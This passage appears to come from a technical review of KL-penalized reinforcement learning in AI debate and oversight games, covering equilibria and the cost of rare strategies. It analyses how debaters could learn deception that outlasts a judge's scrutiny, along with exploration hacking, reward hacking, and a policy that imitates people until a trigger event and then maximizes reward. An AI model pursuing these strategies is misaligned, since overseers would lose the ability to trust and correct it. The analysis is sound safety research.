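- Best-of-64 uses it in about 6%, because no output becomes more than 64 times as probable.
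- A policy trained with a KL penalty could use it in 56%, if it spends all of its divergence on the trick.

Best-of-64 spreads its KL divergence over many small improvements to ordinary speeches, while training can concentrate it on the changes that increase reward most per nat. Testing a judge against best-of-64 speeches and finding few tricks therefore reveals little about a trained debater at the same KL divergence.

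Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which best-of-n gave better trade-offs between win rate and KL divergence than KL-penalized reinforcement learning. This seems surprising, because no policy can earn more average reward at the same KL divergence than the distribution that KL-penalized training targets. The result may be partly because win rate is a different measure from average reward, and partly because the trained policies had not reached their targets.

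### Costs paid once and costs that add up

A debate has several turns, so the cost of a strategy depends on how many times the debater has to do something the starting model wouldn't. The opponent's and judge's words contribute nothing, because they have the same probability whichever policy the debater follows. For a strategy that the debater always carries out, the smallest possible cost is

$$\sum_t \ln\frac{1}{p_t},$$

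where p_t is the probability that the starting model, given the transcript so far, would make the move that the strategy needs at turn t. If the starting model would continue the strategy anyway once it has begun, the later terms are close to zero and the debater pays only for the opening. If the starting model would keep drifting away from the strategy, the debater pays again at every turn.

This table uses invented probabilities to illustrate how differently four strategies behave. The last two columns give the total KL divergence in nats.

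| Strategy | Probability of the opening | Probability of each reply it needs | With 4 replies | With 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain honest argument | 1 in 2 | 95% | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Familiar rhetorical trick, used once | 1 in 20 | any reply will do | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Novel proof | 1 in 100,000 | 95% | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Elaborate deception | 1 in 100 | 30% | 9.4 | 28.7 |

Finding a new proof uses a lot of the KL budget because the starting model rarely produces the key idea. The remaining steps add little KL because they follow from that idea, and the starting model would already defend correct steps. The deception takes little KL to begin, but each time the opponent asks a question, the starting model might admit the problem or contradict itself, and avoiding that takes another 1.2 nats. In this example, the deception uses more KL than the proof after about six replies.

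The 30% figure is debatable. Language models learn from text in which people who tell a lie usually keep telling it, so a starting model might maintain a lie in 95% of its replies. Twenty replies would then add only 1 nat, and the deception would require 5.6 nats in total, less than half as many as the proof. If developers had trained the starting model to admit deception when challenged, the same strategy would require many more nats. Researchers can measure this before any debate training by writing the deceptive opening into the transcript, having an opponent question it, and counting how often the starting model maintains the lie.

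KL from drift in wording also accumulates token by token, even if the drift has nothing to do with strategy. Under a fixed budget, this leaves less KL for a new proof or a long deception.

Many models write hidden reasoning before they speak, and those tokens use the same KL budget. If a debater writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning for a 300-token speech and drifts by 0.001 nats per token, the reasoning uses 5 nats and the speech 0.3. The divergence of the speech alone cannot exceed the divergence of the reasoning and speech together, so a limit on the total also limits how far the speech the judge sees can diverge, but a limit on the speech alone does not limit how far the reasoning can move.

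The KL penalty for a planned trick depends heavily on whether it includes the reasoning. Suppose the starting model thinks "look for what this judge tends to miss" in 1 of 100 debates, and then uses the resulting trick in half of those. Always doing both gives a penalty of ln 200, or 5.3 nats. If the training code penalizes only the speech, given the reasoning that came before it, the planning adds nothing and the penalty is 0.7 nats. A developer should estimate a trick's starting probability with reasoning switched on, since the trick might almost never appear without the planning step.

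### Finding a strategy before training can reward it

All of this assumes that training finds the strategies whose added reward outweighs their KL penalty. A strategy with probability p takes 1/p samples on average to first appear, and about 37% of runs that draw 1/p samples never produce it.

A single appearance of a strategy isn't enough, either. To find out how many are needed, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games. A key usually opens a locked chest in these games, but a few chests have a changed lock that only another tool, such as a hammer, will open. After two failures with the key it is better to switch tools, and the researchers controlled how often the training games showed that switch. They then trained the models with GRPO, which compares a group of attempts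 at the same problem and learns nothing when they all earn the same reward.

The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch was the expected number of groups with at least one winning switch, calculated from the model before reinforcement learning. One run in ten learned to switch with 10 such groups, half did with 35, and nine in ten did with 80. When the switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned it, and training reduced its already small probability by a quarter to a half. The researchers then gave some of these models four or eight times as much training, and 15 of 20 runs learned to switch.

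As long as groups rarely contain two successes, 35 groups correspond to roughly 35/p attempts: 35,000 for a one-in-a-thousand strategy and 35 million for a one-in-a-million one. The number 35 is specific to this game and training recipe. A lower learning rate raised it by a factor of two or three, and a strong KL penalty raised it by a factor of about 1.5. The latter suggests that the penalty slows the discovery of a strategy as well as reducing its net reward, at least in models of up to 85 million parameters playing a toy game.

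These calculations use the starting model's probabilities, which become inaccurate once training begins. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that when each problem came up eight times during training, the chance of a winning switch on those problems grew sixfold in the first 100 steps. Runs that repeated a smaller set of problems more times learned the switch more often than the count predicted. Dividing the same amount of training into eight fresh starts made models less likely to learn it, with 3 of 10 learning to switch in at least one restart, compared with 9 of 10 that trained without a break.

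Whether training can reach a rare strategy depends partly on whether incomplete versions of it earn any reward. Suppose a deception requires three unusual moves, each with a probability of 1 in 100. The complete deception appears about once in a million samples, so seeing it 35 times would take about 35 million attempts. If the first move alone wins a few more votes, training can make it common, then do the same for the second and third. Seeing each move 35 times takes about 10,500 attempts in total. Google DeepMind's debaters earn a share of eight votes, so a partly successful trick can earn a partial reward. A prover that is rewarded only when a checker accepts the complete proof gets no partial rewards to learn from.

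*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) gives some theoretical support for the sampling limit. It defines a *coverage coefficient* as the largest factor by which the target distribution raises the probability of any response. It proves that any algorithm that learns by sampling from the model needs at least about as many samples as this coefficient, or exp(R/β) if that is smaller, where R is the largest possible reward. For rewards up to 1 and β = 0.1, exp(R/β) is about 22,000. Better exploration can greatly reduce the number of responses that people have to score, but the model must still generate the samples.

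The paper's proofs cover a simplified class of models, and the paper also describes a way around the limit. If an algorithm can return to the middle of a response and explore from there, and some further assumptions hold, the relevant factor is the one for each token rather than for the whole response. In a 100-token argument where every token becomes 1.2 times as probable, the factor is 1.2 per token and about 80 million overall. The overall factor still applies to an ordinary training run that scores only finished speeches.

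### Does training reach what the starting model almost never writes?

Researchers usually test whether reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent by measuring *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If so, the trained model should score higher at k = 1, and the starting model should catch up when k is large enough.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on checkable rewards with the models they started from, in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. They measured pass@k, the fraction of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models were better at small k, but the starting models consistently overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter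 starting model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Enough attempts will eventually produce a right answer by luck, so researchers read the reasoning behind the hardest problems each model solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, they found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the starting model's 25 solved problems and 23 of the trained model's 25, so the starting model could solve nearly all of its problems without relying on luck.

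Most of their runs had no KL penalty. When they added one with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower. This is a single comparison, but it goes against the expectation that a KL penalty preserves variety.

Averages like these can hide problems that the trained model gained while it lost others. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models question by question, with up to 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem. Their main test case was ProRL, a recipe for unusually long training runs, whose developers had argued that it extends what a model can solve. The later ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model had never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model could solve. Only 9 of the 48 gains were in mathematics. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the first ProRL model answered 96% correctly in one attempt,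 compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% given 2,048 attempts.

The 48 gains still matter for debate. If a starting model fails a question 4,096 times in a row, its success rate is probably below 1 in 1,400. By the budget inequality, solving that question half the time then takes at least 2.9 nats. Reinforcement learning sometimes moves a model that far, though it more often makes familiar solutions reliable and loses some unusual ones. The losses may be overstated, because over thousands of attempts a checker that occasionally accepts wrong answers will count some of the starting model's lucky guesses as solutions.

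According to Wu and colleagues, ProRL combines the KL penalty with periodic resets of the reference model, so after each reset the penalty measures drift from a recent checkpoint instead of the original model. If every stage reaches its optimum, k stages with the same reward multiply the original odds by exp(kΔr/β), which is the same as training once with β divided by k. With β = 0.05, a trick that starts in 1 in 1,000 outputs and has a reward margin Δr of 0.1 makes up 0.7% of outputs after one stage and 75% after four. A run with resets can therefore have a small KL divergence at every stage and still end up far from the original model.

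The best evidence for new abilities comes from tasks where a model can combine parts it already has. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time, then rewarded it for reducing a string to the right symbol within 256 tokens. Step-by-step solutions to harder problems don't fit within that limit, so the model has to merge several steps into one. The pretrained model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 hardest test problems. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts by merging steps in valid ways it had never seen in pretraining.

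The training problems were all below that difficulty, and 60% of them were easy enough for the step-by-step method to fit. The model could therefore earn rewards on easier problems and apply what it learned to harder ones. The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on a task about simplifying logic circuits. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a related experiment by other researchers, in which models learned two functions separately and then learned through reinforcement learning to apply one after the other.

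*KARL* (2026) reports a similar gain in an agent that carries out tasks over many steps. After three rounds of training, the agent's best result in two attempts was better than the starting model's best in sixteen. Sixteen attempts may be too few to show the reversals that Yue and colleagues found, which often appeared only after tens or hundreds of attempts. Training also left out the questions the starting model never solved, and the trained model solved some of them, which is stronger evidence.

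These results are consistent with each other if what matters is the probability of the next useful step. When each step is rewarded, through easier problems or partial successes, training can reach a strategy that the starting model essentially never writes in full. When only the complete strategy earns a reward, training mostly strengthens strategies the model already produces. For debate, this makes a deception that wins a little more as it gets more elaborate more worrying than one that works only when complete. It also affects honest critics, who may earn nothing for exposing a subtle flaw until the judge understands the whole objection.

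Developers can also raise a strategy's starting probability directly. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models in the usual way, and pass@256 changed by an average of −0.5 percentage points. They then showed each model 20 solutions from a stronger teacher before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, using problems at the edge of what the model could solve. Average pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above that of the starting models. The kind of reinforcement learning was the same, so the teacher's examples and the choice of problems account for the gain. A few transcripts that show a critic exposing a hidden flaw might do the same for an honest strategy that a debater would otherwise almost never try.

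## How does the starting model change the equilibrium of an oversight game?

The calculations so far used a fixed reward for each strategy. In debate, the reward depends on what the opponent does, and the opponent is usually training too. A misleading argument that easily beats a critic that never checks it may lose to one that does. The outcome of training therefore depends on how both models behave at the start.

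### Two penalized players

Suppose a debater D and a critic C each train with a KL penalty. If the critic's policy stays fixed, the debater faces the single-player problem again, and its best reply is its starting distribution reweighted by its expected payoff u against that critic. The critic's best reply has the same form:

$$\pi_D(a) \propto \pi_{D,0}(a)\,e^{u_D(a,\,\pi_C)/\beta}, \qquad \pi_C(b) \propto \pi_{C,0}(b)\,e^{u_C(b,\,\pi_D)/\beta}.$$

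The game is at equilibrium when both formulas hold at once.

A zero-sum game can have many equilibria, but it has exactly one when both players have a KL penalty. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* for a game in which two policies compete to write the response that people prefer. Adding each player's penalty to the other's payoff makes the penalized game zero-sum again without changing incentives, because neither player controls the other's penalty. Equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game are interchangeable, so if there were two equilibria, the debater's policy from one would also be a best reply to the critic's policy from the other. But the formula gives the debater only one best reply to any critic, so the debater's two policies must be the same. The same reasoning applies to the critic.

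*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this point as a *quantal response equilibrium*, a concept from economics for players who choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best one. In the simplest version, a player with nothing at stake picks every action equally often, whereas with a KL penalty it behaves like its starting model.

### A debater and a critic

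In this invented example, the debater argues honestly or misleadingly, and the critic either exposes the flaw in a misleading argument or nitpicks. The debater wins this often:

| | Critic exposes | Critic nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| Honest argument | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Misleading argument | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The critic wins whenever the debater loses. The starting debater misleads 5% of the time, and the starting critic exposes 10% of the time.

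Let m be the share of misleading arguments and e the share of exposing replies. Misleading earns the debater 0.3 − 0.7e more than honesty. Exposing earns the critic 0.7m more than nitpicking, because it only helps when there is something to expose. At equilibrium,

$$\frac{m}{1-m} = \frac{0.05}{0.95}\,e^{(0.3-0.7e)/\beta}, \qquad \frac{e}{1-e} = \frac{0.10}{0.90}\,e^{0.7m/\beta},$$

where the raised e on the right of each equation is the usual exponential base when it stands outside the brackets. More exposing lowers m and more misleading raises e, so the two curves cross once. The last two columns change the critic and keep everything else the same.

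| β | Misleading | Exposing | Misleading, if the critic starts at 1% exposing | Misleading, if the critic never trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 10% | 7% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 25% | 34% | 34% |
| 0.01 | 3% | 44% | 6% | almost 100% |

Without penalties, the debater would always be honest, and any exposure rate of at least 3/7 (43%) would work equally well for the critic. With penalties, some arguments are always misleading.

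Misleading is most common at a moderate penalty because the debater initially gains more from changing its behavior than the critic does. At the start, misleading earns the debater an extra 0.23, while exposing earns the critic an extra 0.035, since only one argument in twenty is misleading. At β = 0.1, these gains multiply the debater's odds of misleading by 10 and the critic's odds of exposing by 1.4. The critic has little to gain until the debater misleads often. At β = 0.01, even a small gain changes the critic's behavior, and misleading no longer benefits the debater.

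A strong penalty therefore helps keep an honest debater honest, but it also makes it harder for a critic that rarely finds flaws to improve. How much each model's starting behavior matters depends on the penalty strength β. If the debater started out misleading half the time, its equilibrium share of misleading arguments would be 55% at β = 1 but still 3% at β = 0.01. With a weak penalty, the critic's starting behavior matters more, because the debater's mixture has to keep the critic mixing between its two options. A critic that starts out exposing flaws 1% of the time doubles the misleading share.

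A natural response is to give the two players different penalties. When both use β = 0.1, the misleading share is 16%. Lowering the critic's β to 0.01 reduces the share to 3%, while lowering the debater's instead raises it to 26%.

A loosely penalized critic can also learn to invent flaws. Suppose the critic has this as a third option and uses it in 1 of 1,000 replies at the start. An invented flaw cuts an honest debater's win rate from 0.6 to 0.4 but works no better than nitpicking against a misleading argument. With both coefficients at 0.1, the critic invents flaws in under 1% of debates. Lowering the critic's coefficient to 0.01 raises that to 59%, and the misleading share returns to 17% because honest arguments win less often. Loosening the critic's penalty only helps if the judge can tell real flaws from invented ones.

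### Smooth replies and a small debate experiment

Exact best replies are hard to learn from in a game played with language, because the number of possible speeches is enormous. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies players who can ask an *oracle*, such as a language model, for a good reply to everything the opponent has done so far. A player's *regret* is how much more they would have earned by using the best single action throughout. Earlier work shows that if the oracle always returns the exact best reply, no efficient method can avoid regret that grows with the square root of N, the number of actions. If the oracle adds random noise to the payoffs before choosing, regret over T rounds grows only like √(T ln N).

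When the noisy oracle's noise follows a Gumbel distribution, as in Chen and colleagues' main algorithm, choosing the action with the highest noisy payoff is the same as sampling actions in proportion to exp(payoff/β), where β is the size of the noise. A KL-penalized player replies in the same way if its starting model treats every action as equally likely.

A language model's starting distribution is far from uniform, and this can speed up learning. Chen and colleagues treat the possible responses as strings of n bits, so there are N = 2^n of them, and ln N is 693 when n = 1,000. Standard bounds for exponential reweighting replace ln N with ln(1/p) when the player starts from a prior that gives the best action probability p. For a strategy with a starting probability of 1 in 1,000, ln(1/p) is 6.9, and the number of rounds needed falls by a factor of 100. The benefit is much smaller for a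 strategy that the starting model almost never uses.

Their debate experiment tested whether noise makes the judge's verdicts more accurate. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 reading-comprehension questions. Only the debaters saw the passage, and one defended the right answer while the other defended the most tempting wrong one. After each of up to five rounds, the judge reported its probability for each answer. The researchers added noise to the probabilities each debater saw, sampled the debaters' speeches at a higher temperature instead of always taking the most likely words, or did both. Each change raised the share of correct verdicts, and the two together raised it most (p = 0.045 on a one-sided test).

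This is weak evidence. The p-value would not be significant after correcting for the three versions tried, and nobody trained the debaters, so we can infer little from the result about where learning would converge.

### Anchored play in Diplomacy

The most developed work on games with a KL penalty comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses a network trained to imitate human moves as the starting distribution. Its algorithm, *piKL*, searches for an equilibrium before each move while penalizing every player for departing from that network.

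Two proven results about KL-regularized play carry over to debate. First, however the opponents play, the KL divergence of a player's average policy from the starting model eventually falls to at most D/β, where D is the largest possible reward and β is the penalty coefficient. With rewards up to 1 and β = 0.1, that limit is 10 nats, which is loose. Second, in two-player zero-sum games, the players' average policies approximate a Nash equilibrium of the unpenalized game, with an error proportional to β.

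Suppose a player's best unpenalized reply at a penalized equilibrium has probability p under its starting model. Switching to that reply would increase the player's penalty by at most β ln(1/p), so it can raise the player's reward by no more than that, or the player would already have switched. With p = 1/100, switching could raise its reward by at most about 0.46 at β = 0.1 and 0.046 at β = 0.01.

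In Diplomacy, the KL penalty often improved play. With a coefficient of 0.1, piKL predicted human moves as well as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much in games against six copies of it. With a coefficient of 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and matched human moves better. But Diplomacy rewards cooperation, so a player gains by knowing what its human-like partners expect. A debater has no partner, so the penalty would help in debate only if the starting model had information that the judge's verdicts lacked.

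Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added the penalty to reinforcement learning through self-play. They found that without it, policies that started from a human-imitating network still drifted to ways of playing that didn't fit with human partners. A debate run that merely starts from a well-behaved model also has no penalty to keep it close to that model.

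The agent Diplodocus computed the equilibrium with a penalty that kept every player fairly close to human play, then chose its own moves with a smaller penalty. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third. The debater-critic example has the same arrangement, with a lightly penalized debater exploiting a heavily penalized critic, which produced the 26% misleading share.

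### Learning the equilibrium

Training may not find an equilibrium even if one exists and is unique. Many standard methods guarantee only that the *average* of the policies played during training approaches equilibrium, while the current policy may keep circling it. Averaging over hundreds of past copies of a large language model is impractical.

Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD to avoid this problem. At each step the policy trains against a mixture of itself and the starting model, and the current policy converges to the penalized equilibrium. After T steps, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(β²(T+1)). Guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 nats takes 8,000 steps at β = 0.1 and 800,000 at β = 0.01. The guarantee assumes exact updates computed over every possible response, so it doesn't apply to real training. Still, a weak penalty makes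 the equilibrium better in the simple debater-critic example but harder to reach, and the equilibrium table doesn't show that difficulty.

Munos and colleagues then trained language models to write summaries, starting from a supervised fine-tuned model and penalizing KL divergence from it. A larger model, PaLM 2 Large, compared the summaries in pairs. A policy trained against a mixture made up mostly of itself beat one trained by pure self-play in 59% of comparisons, and beat one trained only against the fixed starting model in 84%. The researchers caution that they did not tune the methods or aim to show that one is superior. Still, the 84% result fits the last column of the debater-critic table, where a debater learns the wrong lessons from an opponent that never improves.

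In a KL-regularized zero-sum game, two players who do the same job and share one starting model have the same policy at equilibrium. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) proves this for its version of the game. Debate has this symmetry only when both debaters do the same job. A solver and a critic, or a prover and an estimator, generally have different equilibrium policies.

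### When both players can win

The uniqueness proof requires the players' interests to be opposed. Many prover-verifier games don't meet this condition, because a prover with a correct solution and a verifier rewarded for accuracy both want the verifier to accept it.

*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) studies a game between two players whose interests match completely. A generator receives a secret instruction to give a correct or an incorrect answer and picks one from a list, and a discriminator guesses which instruction the generator got. Both earn 1 if the guess is right. If the question is where Barack Obama was born, the players could agree that "Honolulu" signals the instruction to answer correctly. They would do just as well by agreeing that "Nairobi" does, so the game itself gives them no reason to prefer the truth.

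"The Consensus Game" penalizes two players, a generator and a discriminator, for leaving their initial policies, which come from a language model's own answers. It searches for an equilibrium when the model answers a question, without any training. On a set of hard school science questions, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 47.3% under the usual ranking of answers to 58.3%, above the 56.0% published for a model nine times larger. Gains on mathematics and on questions that exploit common misconceptions were small or absent. On a test of helpfulness and honesty with a 13-billion-parameter model, the default penalties gave 61.1%, worse than the 69.2% from the discriminator alone. Penalizing the discriminator a hundred times more heavily than the generator raised the score to 70.6%.

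A KL penalty doesn't remove the bad conventions from coordination games. Suppose two players earn 1 for following the same convention, and each starts with 9 to 1 odds in favour of the truthful one. At β = 0.1, if one player always follows the false convention, the reward multiplies the other's odds of joining it by about 22,000, so it joins 99.96% of the time. The false convention is therefore still an equilibrium. The starting models determine where training begins, and play that begins near the truthful convention tends to stay there. In a prover-verifier game, the verifier's starting judgment is especially important because it can determine which of several equilibria training reaches.

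### What debate theory assumes

The safety-case sketch by Buhl and colleagues doesn't include a KL penalty, and it requires a *global* equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by switching to any other strategy. Their main worry is *exploration hacking*, in which a model deliberately avoids a highly rewarded strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a critic might never try a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about.

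A KL penalty produces a similar gap without any intent on the model's part. A critic trained at β = 0.1 may have stopped improving on its penalized objective and still leave rewarded counterarguments unused, because using them would add more to the KL penalty than to the reward. The training curves would not distinguish this from a true equilibrium.

One test from Buhl and colleagues that could help is to freeze Alice, train Bob further against her, and check whether her reward falls. In the debater-critic example at β = 0.1, removing the critic's penalty and training it to its best reply would visibly cut the debater's win rate, from 0.62 to 0.54. But if Bob's starting model finds the relevant flaw once in a million attempts, further training may not find it either, and Alice's reward would stay the same.

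If a debater's average reward is within ε of the best it could get, and every dishonest answer earns at least Δ less than honesty, then the debater can be dishonest at most ε/Δ of the time. With ε = 0.01, limiting dishonesty to at most 5% takes a Δ of 0.2, and limiting it to 1% takes a Δ of 1, the full range of a win-rate reward.

If the only source of error is the KL penalty, the odds formula gives an exact answer. This table shows the margin honesty needs to keep dishonest answers to 1% of the total:

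| Dishonest share in the starting model | Margin at β = 0.1 | Margin at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.68 | 0.07 |

These margins must hold against the critic's actual strategy. In the debater-critic example at β = 0.1, a margin of 0.17 requires the critic to expose 66% of the time. But if only 1% of arguments are misleading, exposing earns the critic just 0.007, so it stays close to its starting rate of 10%. A 66% exposure rate and a 1% misleading rate therefore cannot be an equilibrium.

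In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the prover chooses which subclaim to pursue after seeing the estimator's probabilities, and has to claim that the estimator is wrong in a particular direction. If neither player can find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, the estimator can assign low probabilities throughout and the prover can't reliably name one that is too low. The paper proves that some estimator can always do this with not much more computation than the prover. A correct argument also fails if its conclusion depends on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims, so an honest prover needs a *stable* argument. The current version, from July 2026, corrects an error in the original definition of stability.

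In this equilibrium, the prover commits to a strategy first, and the estimator then replies. The order matters because the proof builds the estimator by repeatedly playing the prover against itself, which requires a fixed prover. Both strategies can be approximately optimal, meaning that neither player can gain more than a small amount α by changing its own.

The proof shows that a good estimator exists within a certain amount of computation, but not that it is close to a particular starting model, so a KL penalty could penalize it heavily. Suppose the starting model gives a dubious but plausible subclaim a low probability one time in ten. An estimator that always does so for ten subclaims in a row would have a KL divergence of 23 nats from the starting model if the starting model made each choice independently. At β = 0.01, this subtracts 0.23 from the estimator's objective. If one cautious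 estimate makes the next ones cautious too, the divergence could be as low as 2.3 nats. Developers could measure this before training by asking the model for the probabilities of a long list of plausible claims, some of them false.

### Assigned sides

Many debate experiments assign each debater an answer to defend, which changes the starting distribution without adding to the KL penalty. A model that misleads 5% of the time when it picks its own answer might do so half the time when assigned one that may be false. In the debater-critic example at β = 0.1, that change raises the equilibrium share of misleading arguments from 16% to 33%.

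Assigned sides also give the critic regular practice at exposing misleading arguments. If the rules make the debater mislead in half of all training debates, exposing always earns the critic an extra 0.35, and at β = 0.1 the critic learns to expose 79% of the time. If a debater then trains against this critic and can choose freely, it would mislead in only 0.4% of debates, compared with 16% when both choose freely. The "sneaky" provers in prover-verifier training serve a similar purpose. However, half of the debater's training now rewards it for misleading well, so its misleading arguments may win more often than the example assumes.

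Prompts can help the critic too. If an instruction to check each step raises the critic's starting rate of exposing flaws from 1% to 10%, the misleading share at β = 0.1 falls from 34% to 16% with no extra KL divergence.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic decide whether to agree with a proposed solution. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming and logic puzzles, without training any of them. In three of the five pairings, the judge evaluated solutions better with the critic than under consultancy, and accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong ones. In the other two, the critic made no clear difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. The researchers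 present these conditions as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

The payoffs in the game matter even more than the starting shares. Suppose the judge often ignores the critic, so that exposing a misleading argument only lowers its win rate from 0.9 to 0.7. Misleading then beats honesty whatever the critic does, and at β = 0.01 the debater misleads over 99% of the time. Neither a better critic prompt nor a smaller penalty would fix this. A stronger KL penalty on the debater would slow this, but only by keeping the debater from learning what the judge rewards.

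### Shared weights

Using one network for both Alice and Bob, as in the Google DeepMind runs, doesn't change the equilibrium if the network can behave independently under their two prompts, because each role still has its own starting distribution and its own best reply. But Alice's and Bob's rewards always add up to 1, so the policy that maximizes their sum minus the KL penalty is the starting model. Training makes progress because it instead reinforces each role's words using only that role's reward.

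Training code can still set the penalty by role, with one β for Alice's words and another for Bob's. But a real network doesn't keep the roles fully separate. If training Bob to attack weak steps also makes Alice notice weak steps in her own work, sharing helps honesty. If practice at winning as Alice teaches the network what the judge tends to miss, Bob gets the same knowledge and may use it to invent flaws. Guan and Hou avoided this sharing by giving the prover and estimator separate copies of one starting checkpoint, and put the KL penalty only on the prover. Separate copies can't share what they learn, so an estimator that starts out poor at finding flaws gets no help from the prover's improvement.

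## Does a small KL divergence from the starting model rule out bad strategies?

Developers often hope that a model will behave well if it stays close to a starting model that behaves well. Relying on this would be simpler than working out an equilibrium, which takes a lot of information about both players. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the KL penalty in RLHF is there to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high reward by doing something its developers didn't want, though some recent training runs omit it.

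### What a KL budget does rule out

The budget inequality partly supports this hope. It limits merely rare behaviours only weakly, since 10 nats let a policy use a one-in-a-billion strategy about half the time. The limit is strict when the starting probability is extremely small, as it is for a particular string of nonsense. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for token sequences that a reward model (a network trained to score text as people would) rates highly. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under a Llama 2 chat model. Producing it 1 time in 100 would use 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so a KL penalty is good protection against exploits like this.

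A KL limit also works better than some alternatives, such as a limit on *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outputs. If that distance is limited to 0.1, a policy could use a trick in 10% of its debates even if the starting model gave the trick zero probability, whereas any finite KL limit would rule the trick out.

This protection is relative to the starting model, but a developer usually trusts something else, such as the people whose writing the model learned to imitate.

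### An imitator is not the person it imitates

KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so two distributions can each be close to a third and still be far from each other. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show this with a coin example in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. Suppose a trusted coin never lands heads, the starting model's imitation of it lands heads 1% of the time, and the fine-tuned policy copies the starting model exactly. The policy's KL divergence from the starting model is then zero, and the trusted coin's is about 0.01 nats, but the policy's divergence from the trusted coin is infinite.

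- The divergence of the trusted coin from the starting model is 0.01 nats.
- The divergence of the fine-tuned policy from the starting model is 0.
- The divergence of the fine-tuned policy from the trusted coin is infinite, because it sometimes does something the trusted coin never does.

Pretraining minimizes only the forward KL divergence, from human behavior to the model, so it barely penalizes a model for leaving 1% of its probability on something people never do. Reinforcement learning can then raise that 1% to 50% with a KL divergence of 1.61 nats from the starting model.

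Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal imitator leaves room for this. Their imitator uses *Solomonoff induction*, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction that no computer can run exactly. It gives every program that could be generating the trusted people's actions a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, and updates the weights as it observes more actions.

Take any program that has predicted the people well so far. Now write a second program that behaves identically until some event E happens for the first time, and from then on does whatever earns nearly the maximum reward. Since E has never happened, both programs have made the same predictions, and no amount of past data can separate them. The second one only loses weight for being longer. If the extra code takes Δ bits, the imitator must keep at least a share 2^(−Δ) of its weight on programs that switch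 to maximizing reward. A policy that makes the switch therefore has a KL divergence of at most Δ ln 2 nats from the imitator, where

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d.$$

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the reward being maximized, E is the event, and d is a small constant. The remaining term covers the target reward v multiplied by ξ, the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. (The published bound has a constant about twice as large.)

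Suppose the switching rule takes 20 extra bits. Then the switch uses at most 13.9 nats of KL divergence in total, no matter how long the policy goes on maximizing reward. A policy could also imitate people faithfully until the event occurs, keeping its KL budget for afterward.

More data helps only because simple events stop being new once they have occurred. Simple events run out very slowly, because some are easy to describe but far in the future, such as reaching step one trillion. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the time elapsed. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of training data.

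It is unclear how much of this applies to debaters. The theorem depends on a program's length but not on how long it takes to run. "Search all policies for the best one" is a short instruction that no language model can carry out. The theorem also matters only if near-maximal reward is bad, as in the case Cohen and colleagues have in mind, where an agent seizes control of its own reward. In debate, an honest debater with a good judge could also win nearly every time, so high reward is a warning sign only when the judge has exploitable errors. Most debaters also start from instruction-tuned models, which are no longer pure imitators of people.

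### The teacher that learned to say nothing

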